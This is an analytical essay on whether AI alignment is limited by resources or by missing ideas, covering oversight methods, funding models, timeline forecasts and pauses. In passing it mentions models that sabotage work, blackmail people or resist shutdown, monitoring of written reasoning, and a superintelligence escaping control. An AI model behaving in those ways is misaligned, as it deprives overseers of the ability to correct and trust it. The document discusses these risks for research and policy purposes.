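The predictive theory that MIRI wants seems to be at the stage the atomic bomb was at in 1933, before fission was discovered. Researchers can prove theorems about idealised agents, and a computer can check the proofs. But they can't use a proof checker to find out whether a trained neural network resembles the agent in the theorem.

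These scores depend on who assigns them, as the scores for cancer in 1971 did. Someone impressed by the weak-to-strong results could change both "partly" entries for supervision to "yes", raising its score to three. The top and bottom rows are harder to change. A sceptic would have to reject more than one of the four favourable signs for measured failures, while theory would reach only 2.5 even if every sign were scored "partly".

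We also can't tell from a low score whether researchers lack the right idea or a way to check ideas. An AI agent could propose a correct theory of goals, and alignment researchers might be unable to tell it apart from many wrong ones.

### Turning hard parts into easier ones

HIV vaccine researchers partly replaced a slow test with a quick one once they learned which antibodies to look for in the blood, but learning this took decades of basic research.

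For alignment, Bowkis and colleagues suggest practising on problems with known answers. Some tasks are easy for an expert to judge but hard for anyone else, so researchers could test which methods help non-experts reach the expert's verdict. Agents could also try to redo research projects finished too recently to be in their training data. It is hard to know whether success will carry over to problems without known answers. A model that learns to predict the results of existing honesty tests might become good at designing new ones, but if the existing tests don't measure honesty, the model will learn their flaws.

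Another approach breaks a judgement into pieces that people can check. In a debate, for example, two AI systems argue opposite sides until they narrow the dispute to one step, which a person then judges. This suits logical deductions, where one false step is enough to reject the conclusion. A safety assessment is harder because its pieces are probabilities that depend on one another, and existing methods have no good way to combine them.

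Bowkis and colleagues propose having an agent condense a large body of research into a few new studies, which people could read carefully. The new studies would be scored by how well a second agent can predict the original conclusions from them. They could still repeat an error that runs through the whole body of research, since predicting the original conclusions doesn't require them to be true.

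Better tools for reading a model's internals could make some checking unnecessary. Carlsmith notes that if people could see that a model was trying its hardest to give them what they asked for, they would have strong evidence about work they couldn't judge directly. Such tools would help most against deliberate sabotage and less against the honest mistakes that worry Bowkis and colleagues, because a model can try its hardest and still be wrong.

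Paul Christiano, who used to lead alignment at OpenAI, expects better grading to help for the next few generations of models. In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he gives no single current approach better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence, and the hope is that AI systems will work out the rest. People would then have to judge a solution they could not find themselves. In mathematics they can do this with a proof checker, but to judge a new method of supervising AI they would need the ability to evaluate work beyond their own, which is what they lack.

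Researchers can at least test whether supervision that works on easier tasks also works on harder ones. They could choose a supervision method using only tasks that non-experts can judge, predict how well it will do on tasks that only experts can judge, and then have experts mark the results. If the predictions held across several fields and several sizes of gap in difficulty, the optimist's score of three for supervision would have much better support. If they failed whenever the gap grew, more agents and computing power would mainly produce research that nobody should trust.

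## How the classification should change funding

Sponsors should fund different parts of alignment differently, because more staff and computing power can fix a measured fault but may do little for a theory that lacks an idea. This matters more than it did a year ago because giving to AI safety is on course to more than triple in 2026.

### Money is growing faster than the workforce

Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) estimates what the main funders gave in 2025 and will give in 2026. The figures add up to about $570 million and $1.85 billion, with some double counting where one funder gives through another. They include policy work and training as well as technical research, but not what AI companies spend on their own alignment teams.

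More than half of the 2026 money comes from Coefficient Giving, formerly called Open Philanthropy. According to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and building up the field in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and it expects to pass $1 billion in 2026. Much less may go to alignment in the narrow sense. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* counted about $12 million from this funder for technical alignment and oversight projects in 2024.

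Governments give less. In February 2026, a coalition led by UK AISI awarded £27 million to 60 projects chosen from more than 800 applications, according to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* now says a similar program is unlikely in 2026.

The workforce is growing much more slowly than the money. Stephen McAleese counted about 620 people working full-time at technical AI safety organisations in September 2025, roughly twice the number in 2022. He counted about 490 more in policy and other non-technical work. The count misses many academics and Chinese researchers. The technical workforce has grown by about 21 percent a year since 2010, and at that rate it would take six years to match the percentage growth in giving in 2026.

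Dearnaley's view that a lack of funding limits the field more than a lack of people may be out of date. Coefficient Giving reports "more promising projects than there are people to work on them", and says staff time is the main limit on its own grants. Some of the extra money can be spent on computing power, since AI agents now do certain kinds of alignment research for a few dollars an hour.

The people are also unevenly spread. In McAleese's list, about 120 people work at organisations that mainly study the internals of models and 100 at organisations that mainly test models. Only eight work at active organisations devoted to the theory of goals and agency, the part of alignment that looks most likely to need a new idea.

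### Betting on a problem of unknown difficulty

Owen Cotton-Barratt has a simple model for deciding how much to spend when nobody knows how hard a problem is, even to within a factor of ten. The Global Priorities Project's *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* assumes that a problem stays unsolved until the total effort reaches some threshold, which could lie anywhere between a lower limit x and an upper limit y. Each doubling of effort within that range is equally likely to reach the threshold. This gives

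chance of success before z resources = ln(z/x) / ln(y/x)

For example, if x is 100 person-years and y is 3.5 million, the first 10,000 person-years have a 44 percent chance of success, and each further doubling adds 6.6 percentage points.

If the problem is still unsolved after z resources, we can rule out every threshold below z, so z replaces x as the lower limit. The chance that raising the total from z to z′ will solve the problem is then

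ln(z′/z) / ln(y/z)

Suppose alignment has had 10,000 person-years of work without success, and a sponsor is considering doubling the total. If the most work alignment could require is 3.5 million person-years, about what rocketry took through Apollo, the chance that doubling brings success is ln 2 / ln 350, or about 12 percent. If the most it could require is 30,000, the top of the estimate for steam engine safety, the chance is ln 2 / ln 3, or about 63 percent.

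Both figures apply only if some amount of effort within the range is enough. If the sponsor gives that only a probability p, Cotton-Barratt's rule is to multiply the result by p. But p should fall after a failure, and fall further if success had seemed likely. The table starts with an 80 percent chance that the problem is solvable within the range and a lower limit of 100 person-years.

| Upper limit (person-years) | Chance that doubling works, if solvable | Chance it is solvable, after 10,000 person-years of failure | Overall chance |
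|---|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | 63% | 44% | 27% |
| 3.5 million | 12% | 69% | 8% |

The optimist loses more confidence because, under the model with the lower limit, the first 10,000 person-years had an 81 percent chance of success. Someone who thinks alignment is a steam-engine problem therefore has to explain why it isn't solved yet.

The 63 percent figure also applies the model to a case it wasn't designed for. Cotton-Barratt meant it for problems where no tenfold range of difficulty has more than about a 30 percent chance of containing the threshold. With limits of 100 and 30,000, each tenfold range has a 40 percent chance. Setting the upper limit at 30,000 with confidence requires already knowing a good deal about the problem, and most of the optimism comes from that knowledge.

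A bigger difficulty is that the model treats all effort as interchangeable. Ten thousand person-years spent mostly on current models don't bring a theory of goals 10,000 person-years closer, so a sponsor should apply the model to each part of the problem separately. Doing so favours neglected parts. With an upper limit of 3.5 million person-years, adding 100 person-years to a part that has had only 100 gives a 6.6 percent chance of solving it. Adding them to a part that has had 10,000 gives a 0.17 percent chance, almost 40 times lower. The comparison assumes that the two parts are equally valuable and have the same upper limit.

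In a later essay, Cotton-Barratt argues that whole research fields follow a similar pattern, with each doubling of resources adding about the same amount of progress. He allows that returns may be higher in young fields. One study found that the number of first-rate contributors grows with the square root of the total number of contributors in a young field, but only with the logarithm in a mature one. Under the square-root rule, quadrupling the number of researchers would double the number of first-rate ones. That is encouraging for alignment, although the number of first-rate researchers is only a rough measure of progress.

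### How many paths to fund at once

A sponsor who doesn't know which approach will work can try several at once or one after another. The economist Richard Nelson, co-author of the three rules for technological fixes, studied this choice for the US Air Force. *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* (Scherer, 2011) explains that Nelson's 1961 paper uses a made-up fighter aircraft.

Building and testing a prototype takes 20 months and costs $10 million. The design has a 40 percent chance of being good, in which case finishing it takes another 20 months and $50 million. Otherwise, finishing it takes another 50 months and $100 million. The Air Force can build several prototypes and finish only the best. The last column below adds $1 million for each month of waiting.

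| Strategy | Expected cost | Expected months | Cost including delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| One prototype | $90.0 million | 58.0 | $148.0 million |
| Two at once | $88.0 million | 50.8 | $138.8 million |
| Three at once | $90.8 million | 46.5 | $137.3 million |
| Four at once | $96.5 million | 43.9 | $140.4 million |
| Up to three in sequence | $80.4 million | 65.7 | $146.1 million |

Two prototypes are cheaper than one, even before counting the cost of delay, because the second often saves the Air Force from finishing a bad design. Scherer added the last row, which Nelson had left out, to show that a patient sponsor can save money by testing one design at a time and stopping when one is good. In this example, testing in sequence is the cheapest choice if a month's delay costs less than about $500,000. People who expect very capable AI within a few years would consider delay much more harmful,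 so they should fund more approaches at once.

Scherer also worked out how to spread projects over time when each has a 5 percent chance of success and the sponsor wants a 95 percent chance overall. The cheapest schedule over six periods starts with 6 projects and adds 7, 8, 10, 12 and then 17 in later periods for as long as none succeeds. That makes at most 60 projects, the number Britain's Alignment Project funded in one round. Starting small saves money because an early success makes the later projects unnecessary.

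*The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, an earlier memorandum by Nelson (1959), recommends parallel projects most clearly when the advance is large, nobody knows which approach is best, and prototypes are cheap compared with the finished system. Much of alignment meets these conditions. But the Air Force could test a prototype by flying it, whereas a sponsor of alignment theory may fund ten approaches and still not know which one to continue.

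### What each kind of problem needs

Large coordinated teams with plenty of computing power make sense for the parts of alignment that look limited by resources, such as fixing measured faults and finding warning signs inside models. Team members can build on each other's results, and a sponsor can set milestones because an agreed test exists. Some recent commitments fit this approach. Coefficient Giving's grantmakers recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, which works on controlling AI systems that may be misaligned. The chip company NVIDIA has promised computing power worth $250 million over five years for British research on the safety and security of AI agents.

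Parts of alignment that lack an idea need many small, independent grants, each long enough for someone to fail at first. Close supervision suits this work poorly because nobody can write sensible milestones for a search whose direction is unknown. In a survey of research on invention, Nelson (1959) found that sponsors generally kept looser control when they wanted a greater technical advance.

Small grants are now fairly easy to get, but many are short. BlueDot Impact, a training organisation, had made 1,276 grants by November 2026, averaging about $7,200. It decides on its smallest grants in about five days, and its grants for starting new projects last 6 to 12 months. A joint program of two US agencies, DARPA and the National Science Foundation, offers about $1.5 million for one year. A researcher with a five-year idea would have to reapply several times, which favours work that produces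 results quickly.

The bets may also be less independent than the number of funders suggests. Dustin Moskovitz, one of Coefficient Giving's two main donors, also provided $29 million of the $63 million that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended in its main 2026 round. Different people choose each funder's grants, which makes the bets more independent, but if Moskovitz lost interest, several programs would shrink at the same time.

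When a field is limited by its ability to check work, funders should pay for better tests and reviewers before more research. In the earlier example of unreliable reviewers, only 19 percent of the accepted proposals were sound. Requiring proposals to pass a second review with the same error rates raises that share to 52 percent, provided the errors in the two reviews are independent. A sponsor could make reviews more independent by paying one group to check a result by theory and another by experiment.

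Resolution, a nonprofit launched in June 2026 under Geoffrey Irving, plans to combine theory and experiment in this way. It argues that AI agents will do more useful alignment research if theory and experiment can each catch errors that the other misses. Its founders concede that their theories will be simplified, so even a formal proof won't remove the need for experiments.

### A Manhattan Project for alignment

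Some people would prefer one very large program. In 2022, van Merwijk imagined one that would start after leading scientists realised that AGI was only months or years away and probably dangerous. Governments or companies would then put tens or hundreds of billions of dollars and dozens of top scientists into building an aligned system first.

But van Merwijk doubted that such a project would succeed if it started with what was known in 2022. Its members would need a shared understanding of the danger and a rough plan for avoiding it. Without these, he didn't expect even 40 highly motivated top scientists to solve the problem in a few years. He advised first funding the research that would produce the plan. That is sensible for the parts of the problem that lack an idea, but developers can already fix many measured faults without an agreed plan for the whole.

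The alignment researcher John Wentworth worries that a large increase in funding would fill the field with projects that are about alignment in name only. Asked about $100 billion a year in public funding, more than 50 times what the main charitable funders expect to give in 2026, he predicted that such projects would soon make up over 90 percent of the field. Wentworth argues that typical researchers, more than the best ones, determine which work becomes popular. If most of them can't recognise good work, they will reward the wrong work, and politicians who rely on experts will then fund more of it.

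In a hypothetical field of 100 research groups, 30 do sound work. New funding adds 900 groups, of which 27 do sound work. The amount of sound work almost doubles, but its share falls from 30 percent to under 6 percent. This is a clear gain if people can tell which work is sound. Otherwise, newcomers will probably choose a bad group to learn from, and good researchers may have trouble finding each other.

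Wentworth's main example is cancer, where drugs fail in clinical trials more often than in other areas of medicine. He finds it plausible that a tenth of the funding would have produced the same benefits. Failure rates are weak evidence for this, since cancer may simply be harder to treat. He also accepts that trials eventually expose bad ideas, which has allowed cancer research to make steady progress, but he worries that alignment has no equivalent.

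Wentworth's critics replied that machine learning still advances despite being a huge field with plenty of public money. One pointed out that France funds unusually many permanent research posts and has won 13 of the 66 Fields Medals, the top prize in mathematics. But both fields have good tests, since people can check a proof or measure a model's accuracy. Wentworth's warning is therefore strongest for conceptual research and weakest for work on measured faults. He would add that money tends to go to whatever is easy to measure, while the most dangerous problems are those nobody can foresee.

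His objection is also to funders who don't understand the subject, and not every public program is run by such funders. Experts helped choose the 60 British projects from a shortlist of 101. Expert selection takes time, though, and would be hard to keep up if the budget grew a hundredfold.

Resolution is the closest thing so far to a compromise. It wants 40 to 80 staff within two years, working on several approaches that could each fail, under research directors with a lot of freedom. Its founders want these people in one organisation because ideas from one approach may fill gaps in another. If separate groups compared notes only every six months, they would have few chances to do so before superintelligence arrived. The founders admit that experienced researchers are scarce and that Resolution may be taking them from other new organisations. They also don't plan to train beginners, who may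 be the most likely to bring new ideas.

### Paying to find out which kind it is

A sponsor who can't tell what limits some part of alignment can pay for a test before committing the main budget. Suppose a sponsor has $100 million for a part that is equally likely to be limited by resources or by a missing idea. The chances of success are as follows.

| | Limited by resources | Limited by a missing idea |
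|---|---|---|
| One large team | 60% | 5% |
| Many small bets | 20% | 25% |

Without a test, the large team is the better choice, with an average chance of success of 32.5 percent. With a test that identifies the limit correctly four times out of five, the sponsor could use the result to choose between the large team and the small bets, which raises the average to 36.5 percent. If the chance of success is proportional to the money left after paying for the test, the test is worth buying for up to about $11 million.

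Some useful tests would cost far less. Nobody has measured how much adding agents speeds up alignment research, but the August study of ten common faults provides everything needed to do so. Researchers could give each fault to groups of 5, 20 and 80 agents for 48 hours. At $4 an hour per agent, model charges would be about $200,000 for all ten faults, or $1 million for five runs, plus the cost of computing power for the agents' experiments. If the larger groups did no better on some fault, a sponsor would know not to pay for more agents there and could try people with different ideas.

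Agents can't do the same for theory, which has no score to improve. A sponsor could instead give several small teams the same question for a year and keep them from talking to each other. If their partial answers fitted together, a larger program could probably divide up the rest of the work. If each team produced its own definitions, with no way to compare them, it would be too early to hire more teams.

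Large grants can also include a test if their terms are well chosen. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes a base of $108 million and another $52 million that depends on Resolution's hiring and computing needs. Those conditions test whether Resolution can spend the money, but not whether spending it brings alignment closer. Resolution has set a harder condition for its later fundraising. It plans to seek at least ten times its initial goal only if it can first run many lines of research successfully. It also intends to publicise any obstacles it finds, which would help other funders decide what not to scale up.

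The British program could provide evidence at almost no extra cost. It turned down 41 of the 101 proposals on its shortlist, and some of those 41 were presumably almost as good as the weakest ones it funded. In a few years, experts who don't know which projects got the money could compare what the two groups produced.

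## How the classification should change timelines

Governments and AI companies deciding how quickly to build more capable systems need to know roughly when alignment could be ready. If the problem is limited by resources, a forecaster can estimate a date from the remaining work and the number of people doing it. If an idea is missing, the main evidence is how long people have already looked for it.

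### Dating a job of known size

Suppose a job needs another R person-years, S people work on it now, and their number grows steadily. The job then takes

t = ln(1 + gR/S) / g

years, where g is the natural logarithm of the yearly growth factor. For growth of 20 percent a year, g is ln 1.2, or about 0.18.

If alignment has received 10,000 person-years of work so far, and this is a tenth of the job, as Dearnaley guesses, then 90,000 person-years remain. If the workforce has always grown by 20 percent a year, about 1,800 people work on AI safety now, compared with McAleese's incomplete count of 1,110. At the same growth rate, the remaining work would take 12.6 years, until the middle of 2039. The table shows how this time changes with the total work required and the workforce's growth rate.

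| Size of the whole job | Workforce grows 20% a year | Grows 50% a year | Doubles every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30,000 person-years (steam engine safety, high estimate) | 6.0 years | 4.2 years | 3.1 years |
| 100,000 person-years (a tenth done) | 12.6 years | 7.5 years | 5.1 years |
| 3.5 million person-years (rocketry through Apollo) | 32.1 years | 16.4 years | 10.4 years |

A mistake about the size of the job changes the wait relatively little. If the job is really 200,000 person-years, the wait at 20 percent growth rises by less than four years, because a much larger future workforce does most of the extra work. But the table doesn't account for people duplicating each other's work. If λ is 0.6, a workforce growing by 50 percent a year speeds up research by only about 28 percent a year.

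### Dating a missing idea

A common rule for problems with no known schedule is that the longer one has stayed unsolved, the longer it will probably remain so. The Pareto distribution with shape 1 expresses this precisely. After n years without success, the chance of success within the next m years is

m / (n + m)

Alignment has gone 25 years without a solution, so the chance of finding one in the next year is 1/26, or about 4 percent. The chance is 17 percent over the next five years and 50 percent over the next 25. There is a one-in-ten chance that finding a solution takes less than three years and a one-in-ten chance that it takes more than 225.

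The rule follows from assuming that the yearly chance of success is constant but unknown, with every value equally likely at the start. Each failed year makes the high values less likely. A forecaster who thinks such ideas usually come sooner could choose a shape parameter of 2, which raises the chance of success in the next year to 7.5 percent.

The choice of starting date matters more than the shape. Someone who thinks useful work began only with large language models, around 2020, would count six years and get 14 percent. One could instead count effort rather than years. If total work grows by 20 percent a year and the same rule applies to person-years, the chance for the next year is 17 percent, and it passes 50 percent in under four years. These effort-based estimates are too high if most of the new people work on something else. For example, hiring hundreds of people to fix measured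 faults does little to bring a theory of goals and agency closer.

The rule also assumes that the search continues in much the same way. At the start of 2026, after 167 years of failed attempts, it gave the Riemann hypothesis a 0.6 percent chance of being settled that year. An AI model then helped to prove it. A forecaster who expects AI to transform the search for alignment ideas should rely much less on the past 25 years.

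### Why early milestones mislead

A job made of several necessary parts is finished only when the slowest part is. Suppose the measurable parts of alignment will take ten years and the theory follows the Pareto rule. The chance of finishing everything within ten years is then 29 percent. If extra money cuts the time for the measurable parts to five years, that chance is still 29 percent, even though sponsors would have seen milestones met early. The genome project finished two years ahead of schedule, but the missing 8 percent of the sequence took another 19 years.

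Early progress helps us estimate how long the remaining parts will take if the same methods will work on them. AI research gives reason for caution about assuming they will. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that progress has sped up mainly in programming and mathematics, where computers can easily check answers, and notes that other work may not have sped up as much.

Even within programming, steps that look equal can differ in difficulty. Progress is often measured by a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person takes on tasks that the model completes half the time. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for the models. Extending the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending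 it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

### When more capable AI might arrive

The time-horizon measure comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months and had reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. If that rate continued, models would handle a task as long as a full working year, about 2,000 hours, around September 2028.

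The growth rate estimate is fairly reliable. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long people take on each task, which changed the doubling time by less than 10 percent. The horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but at this rate of growth that would shift the 2028 date by only four or five months.

It is less clear how well the tasks represent real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares forecasts built on benchmarks with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80 percent success rate, the projected horizons were 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as those in Google's. If those ratios stayed constant, real work would lag the benchmarks by about a year and a half, but Naam finds that the gap is growing, which would lengthen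 the delay.

METR also tested judgement, and models did much worse. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models designed new tests of AI, and METR's staff judged none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Both tasks resemble the parts of alignment that nobody can score automatically.

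Forecasts of when much more capable AI will arrive have moved sharply earlier since the summer. In August, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gave a 50 percent chance that a *superhuman AI researcher* would exist before 2029. This is roughly the point at which an AI company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. They also gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI would outperform top human experts at virtually everything before 2028.

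Their biggest reason was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Lifland and colleagues report METR's estimate that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate (anything from 1.3 to 3 times would be unsurprising) and that AI caused perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. Outsiders can't easily check this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) accepts that full automation of AI research looks closer. He is less sure that progress would then keep accelerating, since a shortage of computing power for experiments could still slow it.

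In *An Alien Mind*, Jakub Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, expects progress to continue at its present speed until AI systems are improving themselves. He bases this on internal results and gives no exact date, but he expects jumps at least as large as the recent ones within the next few years. Company leaders have an interest in sounding confident, though their recent record is good. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts and found that most people had underestimated progress, while company leaders had slightly overestimated it. Anyone who took the leaders' six-month predictions to mean six to 18 months would have done well.

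Rapid revisions can also overshoot. In January, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra predicted a time horizon of 24 hours by the end of 2026. By March, she thought this forecast was much too low because a new model had already reached about 12 hours (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). METR's November figure of 27 hours is close to the January forecast, though METR had changed its tasks in between.

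If AI that outperforms its overseers arrives at the end of 2027, human effort alone is very unlikely to have alignment ready in time. At 20 percent growth, the 100,000 person-year job would be about 12 percent done, and the chance that someone had found a missing idea would be about 4 percent. If it arrives at the end of 2031, the job would be about a quarter done and the chance of having found the idea would be 17 percent. The outlook therefore depends heavily on how much of the work AI can do and on whether anyone slows AI development.

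### Leaving the work to AI at the end

Some people conclude that AI will do most alignment work in a short period just before superintelligence. Agents cost $4 to $22 an hour in Anthropic's two studies, and at those prices 90,000 person-years would cost between $720 million and $4 billion. If the work divides freely, the main charitable funders could pay even the higher sum with little more than two years' giving at the 2026 rate. But those prices are for work that a computer could score, and the estimate holds only if an hour from an agent is also worth an hour from a researcher on everything else.

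A chain of dependent steps is harder to fit into such a period. Suppose a chain would take people ten years, and AI researchers think 30 times as fast. If thinking takes up 95 percent of the ten years, and the rest is waiting for training runs, experiments and human decisions, the AI researchers finish in about ten months. If thinking takes up 80 percent, they need more than two years. Anyone planning for a one-year final period therefore has to show that almost nothing in the chain requires waiting.

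Pachocki's plan depends partly on AI supplying an idea. He writes that there is no satisfactory theory of how models carry what they learned in training into new situations, and thinks one is unlikely soon without help from more powerful AI. OpenAI is prioritizing research automation over improving its models at mathematics specifically, partly because it wants to automate alignment research. AI could supply the missing idea, as it did in mathematics, but today's training methods improve easily measured abilities fastest. So AI could become very good at making its successors more capable while its judgement about alignment still lags.

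In *If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine*, Michael Dickens objects that this plan uses untried methods on a problem of unknown difficulty, with everyone's lives at stake. He adds that the more work people hand over, the harder it is to tell whether the plan is working. A reader replied that most supporters know this and agree that the risk is unacceptably high, but that this doesn't make failure more likely than success. Both can be right, since a plan with a 20 percent chance of killing everyone would probably succeed, but few people would choose it if they had an alternative.

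### Slowing AI to gain time

The alternative is to delay the arrival of very capable AI, which protects the serial time that Soares worries about losing. How much a delay helps depends on the kind of problem. Suppose superintelligence would otherwise arrive in a year. For the 100,000 person-year job, a pause of about 11.6 years would be enough if the workforce kept growing at its present rate, and 6.5 years if it grew by 50 percent a year. For a missing idea, no length of pause guarantees success. A five-year pause raises the chance of having the idea in time from 4 to 19 percent, and a ten-year pause raises it to 31 percent.

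People who think alignment lacks ideas are often the strongest supporters of a pause, even though they can promise the least about what it would achieve. Their argument depends more on how bad they expect the outcome to be without one.

An important reply is that alignment and capability have advanced together. Pachocki gives two examples. Training on human ratings helped with alignment and was also key to building early AI assistants. Reading a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble became possible only when developers built models that reason in writing. If research steps must happen in order and the next one is to study the next model, a pause in development stops that research too. This applies less to questions researchers can study in existing models, such as why some of them blackmail people or resist shutdown. Researchers have years of work to do on those questions before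 they need a new model.

Pachocki writes that no company has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed "for much longer", and he hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common until companies share safety standards. He thinks the best argument for continuing quickly is that people will need strong, aligned AI to protect computer systems from hostile AI. Lifland and colleagues call for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, partly because they think companies are not on track to align a superhuman researcher, which might then design its own successors.

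The timing of a pause matters as well as its length. If AI assistants triple researchers' output by 2028, a one-year pause then would yield three times as much divisible work as one before they arrived, but about the same number of year-long experiments. Delaying the pause therefore makes sense if most of the remaining work is divisible, but it risks a competitor reaching the dangerous point first.

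### Whether steam-engine difficulty would be too slow

Dickens argues that people would probably die even if alignment were as easy as the "steam engine" level on Olah's scale. He asks the reader to imagine being told in 1765 to build a steam-powered vehicle, with death as the penalty for a serious mistake. Nicolas-Joseph Cugnot finished the first such vehicle in 1769, after four years of work. He forgot to include brakes, which earlier steam pumps had never needed, and allegedly drove the vehicle into a wall.

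Dickens thinks AI developers could make a similar mistake. Their methods might fail on a superintelligence because of flaws that a little tinkering would fix, but the system could escape before anyone fixed them. Developers might also skip the work for fear that a competitor would finish first. More research wouldn't prevent that, because the problem would be a lack of patience or caution.

According to Dearnaley's history of steam safety, engineers took about 200 years to make steam engines reasonably safe, and people used dangerous ones for most of that time. If alignment took anything like that long, a solution would come far too late by any current forecast of AI.

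But the problem took two centuries mostly because so few people worked on it. Over that time, 15,000 to 30,000 person-years comes to an average of 75 to 150 people, compared with perhaps 1,800 working on AI safety today. If alignment needed the same total, and 10,000 person-years of it were already done, a workforce growing by 20 percent a year would finish between early 2029 and the end of 2032. Both dates fall after the 2027 forecasts, and the earlier date assumes that alignment is already two-thirds done, which very few researchers believe.

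A person-year should also achieve more now than it did in 1850, but Dearnaley points out that the guess of 10 percent already includes this gain, because it is based mainly on progress in the last five years. Shortening the forecast to reflect higher productivity would count the gain twice.

Several readers disputed Dickens's analogy. One argued that a superintelligence would probably resemble a larger version of slightly weaker systems, many of which developers would already have trained. This reader accepted that a new kind of failure could appear at any step, but saw no reason to expect one when the previous steps had gone well. Another took Olah's "steam engine" to mean that something like today's methods would keep working up to superintelligence. On that reading, a world with only one chance to get it right would count as harder than the steam engine.

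Dickens agrees that people would probably survive if alignment were easy and methods carried over to superintelligence, though he gives a 10 percent chance of extinction even then. He doesn't expect the methods to carry over, because nobody can predict the properties of a system that can out-think its makers. His essay is therefore more persuasive about the danger of a single untested jump to superintelligence than about steam engines, which engineers could keep improving because they survived the failures.

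### Early work when the date is unknown

Nobody knows when very capable AI will arrive. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, explains why it can be a mistake for a sponsor to prepare for the most likely date. If AI arrives early, there will have been less time to work on safety, so each extra person-year is more likely to make the difference.

His model compares work aimed at AI arriving within 20 years with work aimed at AI arriving in the 50 years after that. As in his model of problems of unknown difficulty, the chance of success rises with the logarithm of total effort, so the value of one more unit of work is proportional to 1 divided by the total. This gives

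value of early-AI work / value of late-AI work = (p₁/p₂) × (n₁/n₂) × (r₂/r₁)

Here p is the probability of each case, n is how relevant today's work would be to it, and r is the total work people will have done before AI arrives. The subscript 1 stands for early arrival and 2 for late. The median guesses for the three ratios among researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute were 0.22, 1.5 and 10. Those guesses make work aimed at early AI about 3.3 times as valuable as work aimed at late AI, even though the researchers thought early arrival much less likely.

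The guesses for the last ratio ran from 1.4 to 30, a range wide enough to reverse the answer. In a second model, where today's work attracts more people later, late-AI work was about one and a half times as valuable. Cotton-Barratt concluded only that early arrival deserved more attention than it was getting. He suspected that people avoid preparing for unlikely cases because they will probably look foolish afterwards.

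The same reasoning works with current numbers. Suppose AI will arrive in either two years or 12, and the later date is three times as likely. At 20 percent growth, total effort on alignment would reach 14,400 person-years in the first case and about 89,000 in the second. If today's work is equally relevant to both cases, an extra person-year is about six times as likely to be decisive in the early one. Since the early case is a third as likely, it contributes about twice as much to the expected value of that person-year.

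Serial work complicates this, because a ten-year chain can't help if AI arrives in two years. Preparing for early arrival means doing work that helps quickly, such as fixing known faults and building better monitors. Long chains depend on AI arriving later, but they still have to start now, because hiring more people later can't make up for the lost years. If arrival is equally likely in any of the next 20 years, a ten-year chain that starts today has a 50% chance of finishing in time, and each year's delay in starting lowers that chance by five percentage points. With divisible work, a sponsor could make up a year's delay by hiring more people or agents later.
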